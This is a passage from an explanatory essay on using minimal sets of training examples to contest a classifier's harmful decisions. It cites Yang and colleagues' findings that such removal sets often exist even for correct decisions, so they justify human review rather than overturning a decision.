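The argument is strongest when removing one example is enough to prevent the harmful output. That example then belongs to every minimal strongly harmful set, so any explanation based on such a set must include it. The student's essay about a cyclist was such a case, and the complaint would have been justified because the human graders had given the essay an A.

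An influential example may have nothing wrong with it. In the film-review case, the training review that caused the mistake was negative and correctly labeled. It resembled the misclassified review mainly because both mentioned sex and drugs. Deleting it would correct this decision without making the classifier better at interpreting reviews. Yang and colleagues say that a person has to judge whether the examples in a removal set are accurate and relevant.

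They also acknowledge that several different sets may each flip the same decision, which lets each side in a dispute choose the set that suits it. In the four-group example, a developer could cite {1, 2} to blame the suppliers of the recipe, and those suppliers could cite {3, 4} in reply. Both would be right about what stops the harm. If training involves chance, the set may also change with the random seed.

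A small removal set may show only that the decision was fragile. Yang and colleagues found that the sets tended to be smaller when the predicted probability was close to the threshold, although even some confident predictions depended on few examples. They did not test whether small sets are more common for wrong decisions than for right ones. Their results for tweets suggest that the existence of such a set is weak evidence of a mistake. For a word-count classifier, retraining confirmed a removal set for 91% of the test tweets, and the sets found averaged about 1% of the training data. The classifier labeled 70% of the tweets correctly, so at least 61% of the tweets had both a correct decision and a set that would reverse it. That is about 87% of the correct decisions.

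A minimal removal set is therefore a good reason to ask for a human review, but not enough to overturn the decision. In the student's case, a teacher would read the essay and settle the grade without anyone having to decide which training examples were to blame.
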